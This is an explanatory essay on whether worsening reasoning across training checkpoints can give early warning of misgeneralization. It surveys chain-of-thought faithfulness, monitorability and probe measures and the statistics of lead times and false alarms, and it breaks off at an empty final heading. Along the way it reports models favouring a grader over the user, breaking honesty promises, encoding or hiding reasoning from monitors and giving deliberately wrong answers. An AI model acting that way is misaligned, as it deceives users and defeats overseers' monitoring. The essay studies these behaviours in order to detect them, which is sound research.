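# Can declining reasoning quality across training checkpoints give early warning of misgeneralization?

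## What does it mean for reasoning to erode before results do?

Misgeneralization happens when a machine-learning model learns a rule or goal that fits its training signal but differs from the intended one on other inputs. As long as both rules give the same answers, nobody can detect the mistake from the answers alone. It becomes visible only on an input where the answers differ, and by then the model may already be in use. Some researchers therefore look for signs of trouble during training in the process that produces the answers. They hope to find that the reasoning behind a model's outputs gets worse while its scores still hold steady or climb, because a developer who measured that reasoning at intervals would then learn of the problem sooner.

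### Training, checkpoints and scores

Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and an algorithm scores the output and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. When the network handles an input, each unit produces a number called its activation. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each question. The activations for a question together record how the network computed its answer.

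The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining on billions or trillions of examples gives the model broad knowledge, and post-training then refines it. One post-training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a chosen set of examples word for word, including any working they contain. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and a scoring process rewards the good ones. When an automatic check can settle whether a final answer is right, as in mathematics or programming, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward then depends on the final answer, not on the reasoning that led to it.

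A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, with roughly 47 days spent on pretraining and related stages and nine on post-training. The team published the intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished models, so anyone can load a partly trained model and test it like a finished one.

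Developers usually plot an outcome metric across checkpoints, such as accuracy, reward, or the rate of some visible misbehaviour, which records only results. Many current models also write out a chain of thought before the final answer, and a reader can examine that too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and justified each line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose the coffee bean. An outcome metric would give that answer full marks, even though one sentence near the end of the reasoning favours the pencil and the candle because two of the riddle's clues don't matter to them, and the next sentence chooses the coffee bean anyway.

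### The agent that ran past its coin

The classic case of misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the far right. Obstacles in between kill the character on contact.

A few years later Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Their skill had carried over to the new levels without the intended goal, so the researchers called the failure *goal* misgeneralization to distinguish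 it from cases where an agent acts incompetently. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" both fitted the behaviour, so the researchers made the wall permeable to check which rule the agent had learned. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

The training reward could not have revealed this. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so both rules earned the same reward, and the reward curve would have looked the same whichever one the agent was learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem. Training selects a network's weights by a score computed on the training data. If two settings of the weights both score well there but behave differently on other data, the score gives no reason to prefer either. The outcome then depends on the network's built-in tendencies and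 on chance, such as its random initial weights. Longer training does not separate the two rules, and neither does testing on new levels with the coin in its usual place. The rules earn different rewards only on levels where they lead to different behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably.

A wrong goal need not score exactly as well as the intended one in training for an agent to learn it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to gather apples in a small grid world while monsters chased it. Shields gave protection but never any reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was good policy. In longer test episodes, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. The training data was enough to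 distinguish the two goals, since the agent was sometimes rewarded for eating apples, but the wrong goal scored well enough for the agent to learn it anyway.

Even when the coin is moved, an outcome metric read on its own can make an agent look partly successful when it isn't seeking the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but inspection showed that it only picked coins up in passing. A baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the small difference may only reflect skill at staying alive.

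The tie seen in CoinRun also arises in large language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that aim for the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in training. Such a model behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell the two apart, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, the researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, and compared what the copies did. They applied this test to two checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. The early checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty 40% of the time after documents saying the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time after documents saying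 it rewarded honesty. At the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The model's behavior had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, a change that reward alone cannot reveal when the grader and developers agree.

### What "reasoning quality" can mean

Researchers measure at least three different things under the word "reasons". Some check whether the steps in the written reasoning are sound and whether the text discloses what influenced the answer. Others measure dependence, which is whether the answer would change if the reasoning changed. Others study the inner mechanism, to see whether the computation in the weights and activations implements the intended rule. Only the question about mechanism applies to the CoinRun agent, because it writes nothing.

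It would be convenient if these rose and fell together, but they can come apart. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, separated them on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model on doctored examples:

- For post-hoc reasoning, the prompt gave away the answer and the model learned to write out a full, correct derivation all the same. The text reads well and the answer does not need it.
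- For encoded reasoning, the researchers rewrote numerals and key words in the derivations with a fixed codebook. The answer still depends on the text, but an ordinary reader cannot follow it.
- For internalised reasoning, they replaced each derivation with working from an unrelated puzzle, such as date arithmetic under a question about strings of bits, and kept the right answer. Any useful work then has to happen in the activations.

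The symptoms appeared at different speeds during fine-tuning, which is a reason to test more than one checkpoint. Because the models were built to fail, the experiment shows that the separations are possible but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them. Liu and colleagues do point to a general cause for the post-hoc kind, which is that training usually rewards a correct final answer whether or not the model reached it through the written steps.

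A model can also reason candidly while following a bad rule. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, a user asked an o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The chain of thought openly chose to satisfy the grader instead of the user. On tests designed to bring out this tendency, two checkpoints from the o3 run reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action that suited it in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any written reasoning about the grader.

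A model's behaviour does not establish its mechanism either. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute those outputs in radically different ways, one from robust features and the other from brittle shortcuts. So evidence about one kind of reasoning quality is not automatically evidence about another. If a chain of thought becomes harder to read, a developer loses a way to inspect the model, but the model may still be applying the right rule.

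### The hypothesis and its rivals

Let R(t) be a measure of the quality of a model's reasoning at checkpoint t, and let Y(t) be an outcome metric at the same checkpoint. The early-warning hypothesis is that R gets worse at some checkpoint t, Y gets worse at a later checkpoint t + L, and the first change predicts the second. The gap L, counted in training steps, is the lead time. Many quantities drift over a long run, and some will happen to change before Y does, so the order of the changes isn't enough to show that R predicts Y. Later declines in Y must also be more common in runs where R has dropped than in runs where it has not.

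In another grid world from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer remained. Reward climbed to a peak as the agent learned to chop, then stayed close to zero for a long time after it had felled nearly every tree. The researchers also measured the agent's readiness to chop at each number of remaining trees. Just after the peak, it still chopped when only one to three trees were left and regrowth was slow. Someone tracking this readiness during training might have foreseen the collapse, but the researchers used it to explain the collapse afterwards. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is similarly retrospective, because researchers first work out the finished mechanism and then search the saved checkpoints for its beginnings.

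Whether reasoning erodes before results do depends partly on the choice of Y. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained small language models to reason in their activations without writing the steps down. With one training method, accuracy on a puzzle about paths through a graph rose while the models became less likely to change their answer when an edit to the graph changed the correct one. That looks like erosion in the sense of the hypothesis. If Y is accuracy on the original puzzles, it improved during this apparent erosion. If Y is instead accuracy on the edited puzzles, it fell at the same time as the measure of reasons, which is unsurprising because both come from the same answers. The result is important evidence that scores can hide a change in reasoning, but whether it counts as a warning is a separate question.

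The hypothesis has several rivals, each of which would produce a different pattern across checkpoints. One is that reasoning and results may change together because the same weight updates damage both. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives an example from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. It compares when a statistical predictor first raised an alarm with when misbehaviour first crossed a 6% threshold. Four alarms came before the crossing, 16 came at the same checkpoint, and four came after, for a mean lead time of 0.4 steps. Such an alarm may detect misbehaviour reasonably well, but it gives almost no advance warning.

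Reasoning may also change after results do. A model might pick up a bad habit first and only later begin to write justifications for it, and then the chain of thought would confirm what the outcome metric had already shown. Or reasoning may change without any harm following. Barez and colleagues report that the components that carry out an algorithm inside a network can change during training while the algorithm survives, so a measure tied to particular components could show a large change in a model that is working as intended.

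The reasons may also never have been good, a possibility that the word "erode" tends to obscure. An agent that learned "move right" in its first successful levels would have had no better rule to lose. Jin and colleagues found something similar with a second training method, where from the earliest checkpoints onward the models barely responded to the edits. A low initial reading could still alert a developer, but an alarm triggered by a fall in the measure would never go off during the run.

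## How is the quality of a model's reasoning measured at a checkpoint?

To tell whether a model's reasoning is getting worse, or was poor from the start, a researcher needs a score that is comparable across checkpoints. The researcher can get one by editing the question, cutting the reasoning short, showing the reasoning to a second model, planting a hint, or reading the activations directly. These methods measure different things, but they all need the same test questions at every checkpoint. Otherwise, a change in the score may come from the questions rather than the model.

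### Editing the question

If a model works out its answer from the facts in a question, changing a fact that matters should change the answer. Jin and colleagues built their test from puzzles with sentences like "Every wug is a dax" and "Every dax is a fep", followed by a question like "Is a wug a fep or a zop?" They changed one sentence in each puzzle to make the other option correct. In this example, "Every dax is a fep" becomes "Every dax is a zop". A search program then followed every chain of statements in the edited puzzle and confirmed that the new answer was correct and the old one wasn't.

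Contrast consistency is the share of puzzles that the model gets right in both versions. Counterfactual responsiveness divides that share by accuracy on the originals:

counterfactual responsiveness = contrast consistency ÷ original accuracy

Suppose an early checkpoint solves 50 of 100 original puzzles and also solves the edited version of 20 of those. Its contrast consistency is 0.20, and its counterfactual responsiveness is 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40. A later checkpoint solves 80 originals, but still only 20 in both versions. Contrast consistency stays at 0.20, while counterfactual responsiveness falls to 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. Contrast consistency mixes skill with responsiveness, whereas counterfactual responsiveness is calculated only from the originals the model solved. However, that group changes as the model improves, so the 30 newly solved puzzles may account for some of the fall.

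The test measures whether the answer depends on the relevant facts. It doesn't require written reasoning, so it also works on models that reason only in their activations. A high score doesn't prove that the model reasoned well, because a model using a shortcut can also change its answer to match an edit. In 335 of Jin and colleagues' 405 puzzles, the edited sentence was the last link in the chain, so a model that relied only on the last link might pass many of them.

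A model that reasons well could still score low because the edited puzzles look unusual to it. To check for this, the researchers also edited 345 of the puzzles in a way that left the correct answer unchanged. A model that has trouble with any edit should do badly on both kinds, while one that ignores the edited fact should fail only when the edit changes the answer. The check isn't conclusive, because a model can also answer the second kind correctly by ignoring the edit.

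Every checkpoint was tested on the same 405 pairs. The other 95 test puzzles were excluded because they had alternative routes to the answer, so no single edit could change it. The selection depended only on the puzzles, not on any model's answers. It still affected the test's difficulty, because it kept all 12 of the six-step puzzles but only 67% of the three-step ones. Making a new selection at each checkpoint could change that mix, and therefore the score, even if the model stayed the same.

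### Cutting the reasoning short

A second approach, which goes back to perturbation tests from 2023, alters the chain of thought instead of the question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. If further sentences no longer changed the answer, the model had probably already settled on it and was writing a justification. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) combined such cuts with corrupted reasoning and counted how often the answer changed.

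Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the cuts into a single score, which they call the causal importance of reasoning. They cut after each token, the word or word fragment that a language model writes in one step. Let T be the number of tokens in the reasoning, and let p_k be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer when it has only the question and the first k tokens. Then:

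causal importance = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities p and q with midpoint m, it is the average of KL(p, m) and KL(q, m), where KL(p, m) = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)). It ranges from 0, when p and q are equal, to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

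For example, suppose the probabilities after each token in a four-token chain are 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The last two match the final value and contribute 0. For each of the first two, the midpoint of 0.2 and 0.9 is 0.55, the two KL terms are about 0.258 and 0.293, and their average is 0.275. The score is (0.275 + 0.275 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.14 nats. If the probability had been 0.9 from the first token on, the score would have been 0.

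This measures how much the model's answer depends on the written reasoning, not whether that reasoning is good. The formula uses the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct, so a model that relies on mistaken reasoning can score as high as one that relies on sound reasoning. Reasoning in a private code can also score well if the answer depends on it.

The score also depends on where the text gets longer. If the model adds four tokens of filler after its answer is settled, the same two low values are spread over eight tokens and the score halves to 0.07. Adding four tokens of hesitation at the start instead would raise it to 0.21. In one model that Yu and colleagues trained, causal importance had a correlation of 0.7 with reasoning length, so anyone tracking the score across checkpoints should also track length.

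A model's growing confidence can also change the score. If training raises the last two probabilities in the example from 0.9 to 0.99, causal importance rises from 0.14 to about 0.20, even though the same tokens still determine the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) found a related problem with measures based on KL divergence. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. One model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and the other's 54.3%, so the first was clearly more faithful by that standard. A KL measure of how much the answer needed the reasoning wrongly ranked the other model higher. A second KL measure, of how much the answer relied directly on the prompt, became erratic at a checkpoint whose answers were nearly certain. Jia and colleagues came to prefer measures based on gradients, which estimate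 how strongly the answer would react to a small change in each token.

In a truncation test, each checkpoint writes its own reasoning, so only the questions can stay the same across checkpoints. This makes it more important to keep them the same, because a batch of easy questions that the model can answer without reasoning would lower the measured causal importance of its reasoning even if the model hadn't changed.

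### Showing the reasoning to a second model

Yu and colleagues pair causal importance with sufficiency of reasoning, a measure of whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. They delete the model's answer wherever it appears in the text, then give the rest to a separate model, the verifier, and tell it to follow the steps and add nothing. The verifier answers twice, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ, and a checkpoint's score is the average over many questions.

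Suppose someone has three boxes of four pens and gives away five, and the question is how many pens remain. One model writes "3 × 4 = 12, then 12 − 5 = 7" and answers 7. With the 7 deleted, a verifier can still complete the subtraction without seeing the question, so the score is 1. Another model writes "multiply the boxes by the pens in each and subtract the ones given away". A verifier can get 7 from this if it has the question, but not without it, because the reasoning contains no numbers, so the score is 0. If the verifier's answers with and without the question agree for 6 questions out of 10, sufficiency is 0.6.

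Sufficiency measures the quality of the reasoning text for a reader. A model might produce sufficient reasoning and never use it, so Yu and colleagues report sufficiency together with causal importance. They describe the measure as permissive because a capable verifier can fill in missing steps. The measure also compares the verifier's answers only with each other, so reasoning that leads clearly to a wrong answer counts as sufficient. Taken literally, the formula would also count two replies of "no answer found" as agreement.

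Jia and colleagues call this property "completeness", meaning that once you have the reasoning, the prompt adds no information about the answer. They note that their framework has the same kind of loophole, because uninformative answers can satisfy this condition trivially. They use "sufficiency" to mean that the reasoning leaves a reader with little uncertainty about the answer, so two papers that report "sufficiency" may be measuring different quantities.

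The easiest way to inflate the score is to copy the question into the reasoning, because the verifier then sees the question both times. Yu and colleagues made a stricter version of the score that also removes paraphrases of the question. They had particular reason to do this because some of their experiments rewarded the model for sufficiency, which gave it an incentive to inflate the score this way.

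The questions and the verifier both have to stay the same across checkpoints, or an upgrade to the verifier could look like an improvement in the model. The choice of verifier may not matter much: when Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini on the same reasoning, the changes over training measured with each verifier had a correlation of 0.97. However, those are two fairly similar models from one company.

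### Planting a hint

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measure whether the reasoning reveals something the developer would want to know, such as that the model took its answer from a hint. None of the measures above tests this. A second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and predicts a particular property of the first model's behaviour, and monitorability is how well it can do so. The reasoning doesn't have to fully describe the computation, as long as a reader can detect the property from it.

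The score is the product of two rates. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced answers and does not flag 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. One that flips a coin scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues call the score g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates.

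They chose g-mean² over F1, a more common score, because the behaviour's frequency may change during training. On 100 influenced answers and 100 others, the monitor that scored 0.72 has an F1 of 0.84. If a later checkpoint follows hints less often, so that only 10 answers in 200 are influenced, F1 drops to 0.43, even though the monitor is as good as before and its g-mean² is still 0.72. Anyone plotting F1 across those checkpoints would wrongly conclude that the reasoning had become less revealing.

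Multiplying a monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate works when the researcher knows which cases have the property the monitor should detect. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated. Cases with a planted hint are less certain, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have chosen it anyway. Guan and colleagues therefore run each question many times with and without the hint. In their example, a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the matching answers. A monitor that flags at least 71% of the matching answers gets a true positive score of 1, and one that flags 60% gets 0.60 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.85. The true negative rate is the geometric mean of the rates with and without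 the hint, so a monitor can't score well by handling only the easy cases without a hint.

A single change of answer is weak evidence that a hint influenced a model, so researchers need repeated runs. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) looks at questions that a model got wrong, then got right after a hint that its reasoning never mentioned. The model solved 59% of those questions on one fresh attempt without the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that whether a model mentions a hint can also be a misleading measure of whether its reasoning is faithful.

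A monitor can also rely on a shortcut, flagging any reasoning that mentions the hint and ends on the hinted answer, whether or not the hint caused that answer. To test for this, Guan and colleagues wrote examples by hand that fit this pattern but in which the hint was not the cause. Their monitor rarely flagged them.

Keeping the same questions, hints and monitor at every checkpoint is necessary but not enough to make the scores comparable. One of the tests tells the model that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced hazardous knowledge, and the monitor has to spot deliberately wrong answers. During a large reinforcement-learning run, the uncorrected score appeared to drop at later steps, which looked much like an early warning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the drop to noise. The instruction had almost stopped affecting the model,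 so many of the supposedly deliberate errors were ordinary mistakes, and the reasoning contained no sign of intent for the monitor to detect. They now use 60% of the runs of each question to decide whether the instruction has a real effect, and compute the score from the rest. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions passed that filter, and the team treats the score there as too unreliable to report.

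### Reading the activations

The remaining measures use the model's internals rather than its text. When researchers have fully worked out a small network's algorithm, they can isolate or delete the parts that carry it out. For larger models, they usually settle for a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations. They run the model on examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fit the weights so that the sum is high for one label and low for the other. They then test the probe on new examples.

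A concept vector is a simpler, related measure that needs only averages. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* uses one for each of seven traits, including honesty and harmlessness. For harmlessness, the researchers wrote five system prompts that told the original model to be safe and five that told it to be unsafe, and combined each with 30 questions, which gave 150 sets of activations on each side. They averaged each side, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the resulting vector to length 1. At every later checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, and measured how far that average had moved along the vector.

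Suppose a model has only two activations per prompt. If the "safe" average is (4, 5) and the "unsafe" average is (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the original model's average on the neutral prompts is (2, 1), its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A later checkpoint with an average of (1, 1) projects to 1.4, a shift of −0.6, away from "safe". The neutral prompts have to be the same at every checkpoint, because medical questions and small talk may well have different projections even in an unchanged model.

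These methods come closest to the inner mechanism, but they detect information without showing how the model uses it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested probes on a task about boxes whose contents change. The probes recovered the initial contents 54–87% of the time and the current contents at most 29% of the time, so they were mostly detecting what the prompt had stated rather than the result of the model tracking the changes.

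A researcher who follows a probe across checkpoints must also choose whether to freeze or refit it. A frozen probe always measures along the same direction, but training can move the information to another direction. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for properties such as harmful requests and private data, then fine-tuned the models. In 43–54% of the tests, depending on the type of fine-tuning, the probe's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) fell by at least 0.05. Freshly trained probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was generally still there. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and the researchers restored them without labels by fitting a map between the old and new activations on the same inputs.

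Refitting a probe at each checkpoint lets it follow information as it moves within the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a frozen probe with a refitted one during a reinforcement-learning run on code, testing whether each could identify which items the prompt had paired. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, about twice the decline of the refitted probe, which fell to 0.792. The gap shows that the frozen probe had become outdated, but it does not cleanly separate information that moved from information that was lost.

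Refitting a probe can also mislead, as Jayabahu (2026) shows with a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the correct answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations may track either one, and there is no way to tell which from the fitting data. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the answer will look like a truth probe that has inverted.

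Jayabahu compared 14 wordings of the instructions without changing the model's weights. With one wording, a refitted probe and a frozen probe were both perfect on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Had those been two checkpoints, the refitted probe's score would have suggested that the model had stopped representing the truth. Frozen probes can also mislead. When the model had to infer the bit instead of reading it in the prompt, a frozen probe from the easier task fell to 0.282 on one model, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe, and fitting probes on cases where the candidate labels differ.

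## What must a measure do to count as an early warning?

To use one of these measures as a warning, a developer needs a rule for when to raise the alarm and another for when the harm has begun. The lead time from alarm to harm can look long for reasons unrelated to whether the measure predicts the harm, and the developer can identify most of these reasons with simple arithmetic.

### Thresholds and checkpoint spacing

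Suppose a probe score and a misbehaviour rate both follow the curve 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 100)/10)), where t is the training step. The curve climbs from near 0 to near 1 and passes 0.5 at step 100. A researcher sets the probe's alarm at 0.1 but counts the model as misbehaving only at 0.5. The curve reaches 0.1 when (t − 100)/10 = ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2, at about step 78, so the probe appears to lead by 22 steps. But the probe adds nothing, because the two values are identical at every step and the researcher could have had the same warning by acting when the misbehaviour rate reached 0.1.

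Every lead time depends on the threshold that triggers the alarm and the threshold that defines the event. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) studies grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. The alarm goes off when a ratio describing how cleanly the activations separate different answers reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. The event is the first test accuracy above 95%. Golwala picked the alarm threshold on one separate run and kept it fixed, which rules out tuning it to each result, but different thresholds would still have given a different lead time.

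A more sensitive threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a sensitive threshold gave up to 16 days' notice, with a false-positive rate above 50%. A stricter one lowered that rate to about 10% and detected up to 65% of the collapses.

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can measure a lead. Golwala logged results every 100 steps. If an alarm first shows at step 400 and the event at step 900, each crossing happened somewhere in the preceding 100 steps, so the reported lead of 500 could be anything from 400 to 600. Crossings that fall between the same two checkpoints look simultaneous, whichever came first. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* used checkpoints 10 steps apart, so each of the 16 alarms that coincided with the onset of misbehaviour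 could have come almost 10 steps before or after it.

### False alarms over a whole run

A monitor that rarely flags a safe checkpoint can still be likely to raise a false alarm during a long training run. If it wrongly flags 2% of safe checkpoints and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98^13, or about 23%, over 13 safe checkpoints and about 87% over 100. A developer who stopped training at every alarm would rarely finish a run of 100 checkpoints.

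Real checkpoints are not independent, because neighbouring ones share nearly the same weights and are usually tested on the same questions. A quirk that causes a false alarm at one checkpoint will therefore probably cause one at the next. If all 13 checkpoints of a run gave the same reading, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the run would stay at 2%. The true figure for most runs is probably between 2% and 23%, and the only way to find it is to count how many whole runs contain a false alarm.

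The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* raised false alarms on five of 251 safe checkpoints, a false-positive rate of 2.0%. All five came from runs that later crossed the 6% misbehaviour threshold, so although they count as errors when each checkpoint is scored separately, they gave the early warning a developer wants. The monitor raised no alarms on the 156 checkpoints from the 12 runs that never crossed the threshold, where independent errors at the same rate would have produced about three. With only 12 such runs, though, even a monitor that raised false alarms in 22% of safe runs would have about a 5% chance of raising none.

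One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row. If errors are independent, this would cut the 87% above to about 4%. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* tested this on simulated fish stocks and found false signals in only 7% of the stocks that did not recover, but the signals came later. Waiting helps less when errors are correlated between neighbouring checkpoints.

### The size of the behavioural test

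The measured lead also depends on how reliably the behavioural test detects the harm. Suppose a model begins to misbehave in 1% of its answers at step 500, and a probe detects this at the same checkpoint. A behavioural test that samples 100 answers has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including no bad ones. If the test misses the problem at step 500 and finds it at step 600, the researcher records a lead of 100 steps that exists only because the sample was small. With 300 answers, the chance of missing the problem at step 500 drops to about 5%, so the lead will usually disappear.

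A probe can detect a slight shift in the average activation over a hundred prompts, while a test that counts bad answers detects nothing until one appears. Since the checkpoints are saved, a researcher can check whether bad answers began before the recorded onset by sampling many more answers from each checkpoint between the probe's alarm and that onset.

### Trends that every run shares

A signal can precede an event in every run just because training passes through its stages in a fixed order. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how far the units inside small networks had converged on one mathematical pattern, a sign that a general solution was forming. The units often converged before grokking. But memorisation, an earlier stage of training, also preceded grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, with a longer lead on average. Sivasankar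 withdrew an earlier version's claims that the signal caused and predicted grokking.

A better test is whether runs with earlier alarms also have earlier events. Here are two invented sets of five runs:

| Alarm (step) | Event, set A | Event, set B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 800 |
| 200 | 700 | 600 |
| 300 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 900 | 700 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 900 |

In both sets, every alarm comes before its event, by an average of 500 steps. The rank correlation between alarm and event times is 1 in set A but only 0.3 in set B. Sivasankar's correlation, pooled over tasks, was 0.18.

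A high correlation isn't enough either. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in random seed, and tried to forecast when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. One alarm tracked an internal component that this skill builds on, which attends to the preceding token. The other tracked training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Both alarms ranked the runs by when they learned the skill with a correlation of 0.977, but the component gave a median lead of 975 steps, while the loss gave only 50 because it was detecting a change already under way.

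For misgeneralization, the measure also has to improve on a forecast from current behaviour. R(t) must help predict Y(t + L) even when Y(t) is already known. Suppose 200 runs all misbehave 2% of the time at step 1,000, and reasoning quality has recently fallen in half of them. If 30 of the 100 runs with a fall later become seriously harmful, compared with 10 of the other 100, the runs with a fall had three times the risk. If the figures are 20 and 20, the measure adds nothing to the forecast, however strongly it correlates with misbehaviour across a wider set of runs.

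### Measures chosen after the fact

Researchers who already know how a run ended have many ways to find a signal in it. If someone tries 20 useless measures, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

Knowing the finished solution gives a subtler advantage. One of Sivasankar's tasks was multiplication with remainders, where putting the possible answers in a particular order makes the network's solution easy to see. With the answers in that order, the measure crossed its threshold before grokking in all 20 networks trained with the modulus 97. With the same activations in ordinary numerical order, it crossed before grokking in 3 of the 19 networks where it crossed at all. The better result relied on an ordering that mathematicians already knew, and nobody has an equivalent for a model that might be learning to deceive.

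Studying only the runs that went wrong creates another bias. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated animal populations whose living conditions never changed. A few hundred still died out by chance. Just before those collapses, two standard warning signs tended to rise more than in the simulations as a whole, even though nothing was pushing the populations towards collapse.

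Rare harms make the problem worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training runs go wrong, and an alarm goes off in 45 of them and in 95 of the 950 healthy ones. Someone who examines only the bad runs will report that the alarm catches 90% of them. But only 45 of the 140 runs with alarms went wrong, so a developer who sees the alarm in a new run should expect about a 32% chance of trouble.

The remedy is to fix the measure and thresholds in advance, then test them on new runs, including some in which the event cannot happen. Howe made such runs by removing all repetition from the training data or by using networks too shallow to learn the skill, and the component-based alarm did not go off in any of the 15. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the preceding token was useful for something else, and the same alarm went off in all 10 runs where the skill could not form. Requiring a behavioural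 sign at the same checkpoint removed these false alarms. A reasoning measure could also give false alarms, since a chain of thought might change merely because the model has learned to write more briefly.

On new runs with a wider network or a different language, Howe's frozen rule predicted the event to within a 300-step window 19 times out of 20. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, more than doubled the gap between alarm and event, so the same window would have failed there. A probe that needed no labels had shown a lead of 34,200 steps during development, but it gave false alarms on new runs and turned out to be detecting mostly Howe's own changes to the training procedure. These results all concern a known skill in small models. A company training one very large model has no comparison runs and often doesn't know which component to watch.

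### The cheapest rival

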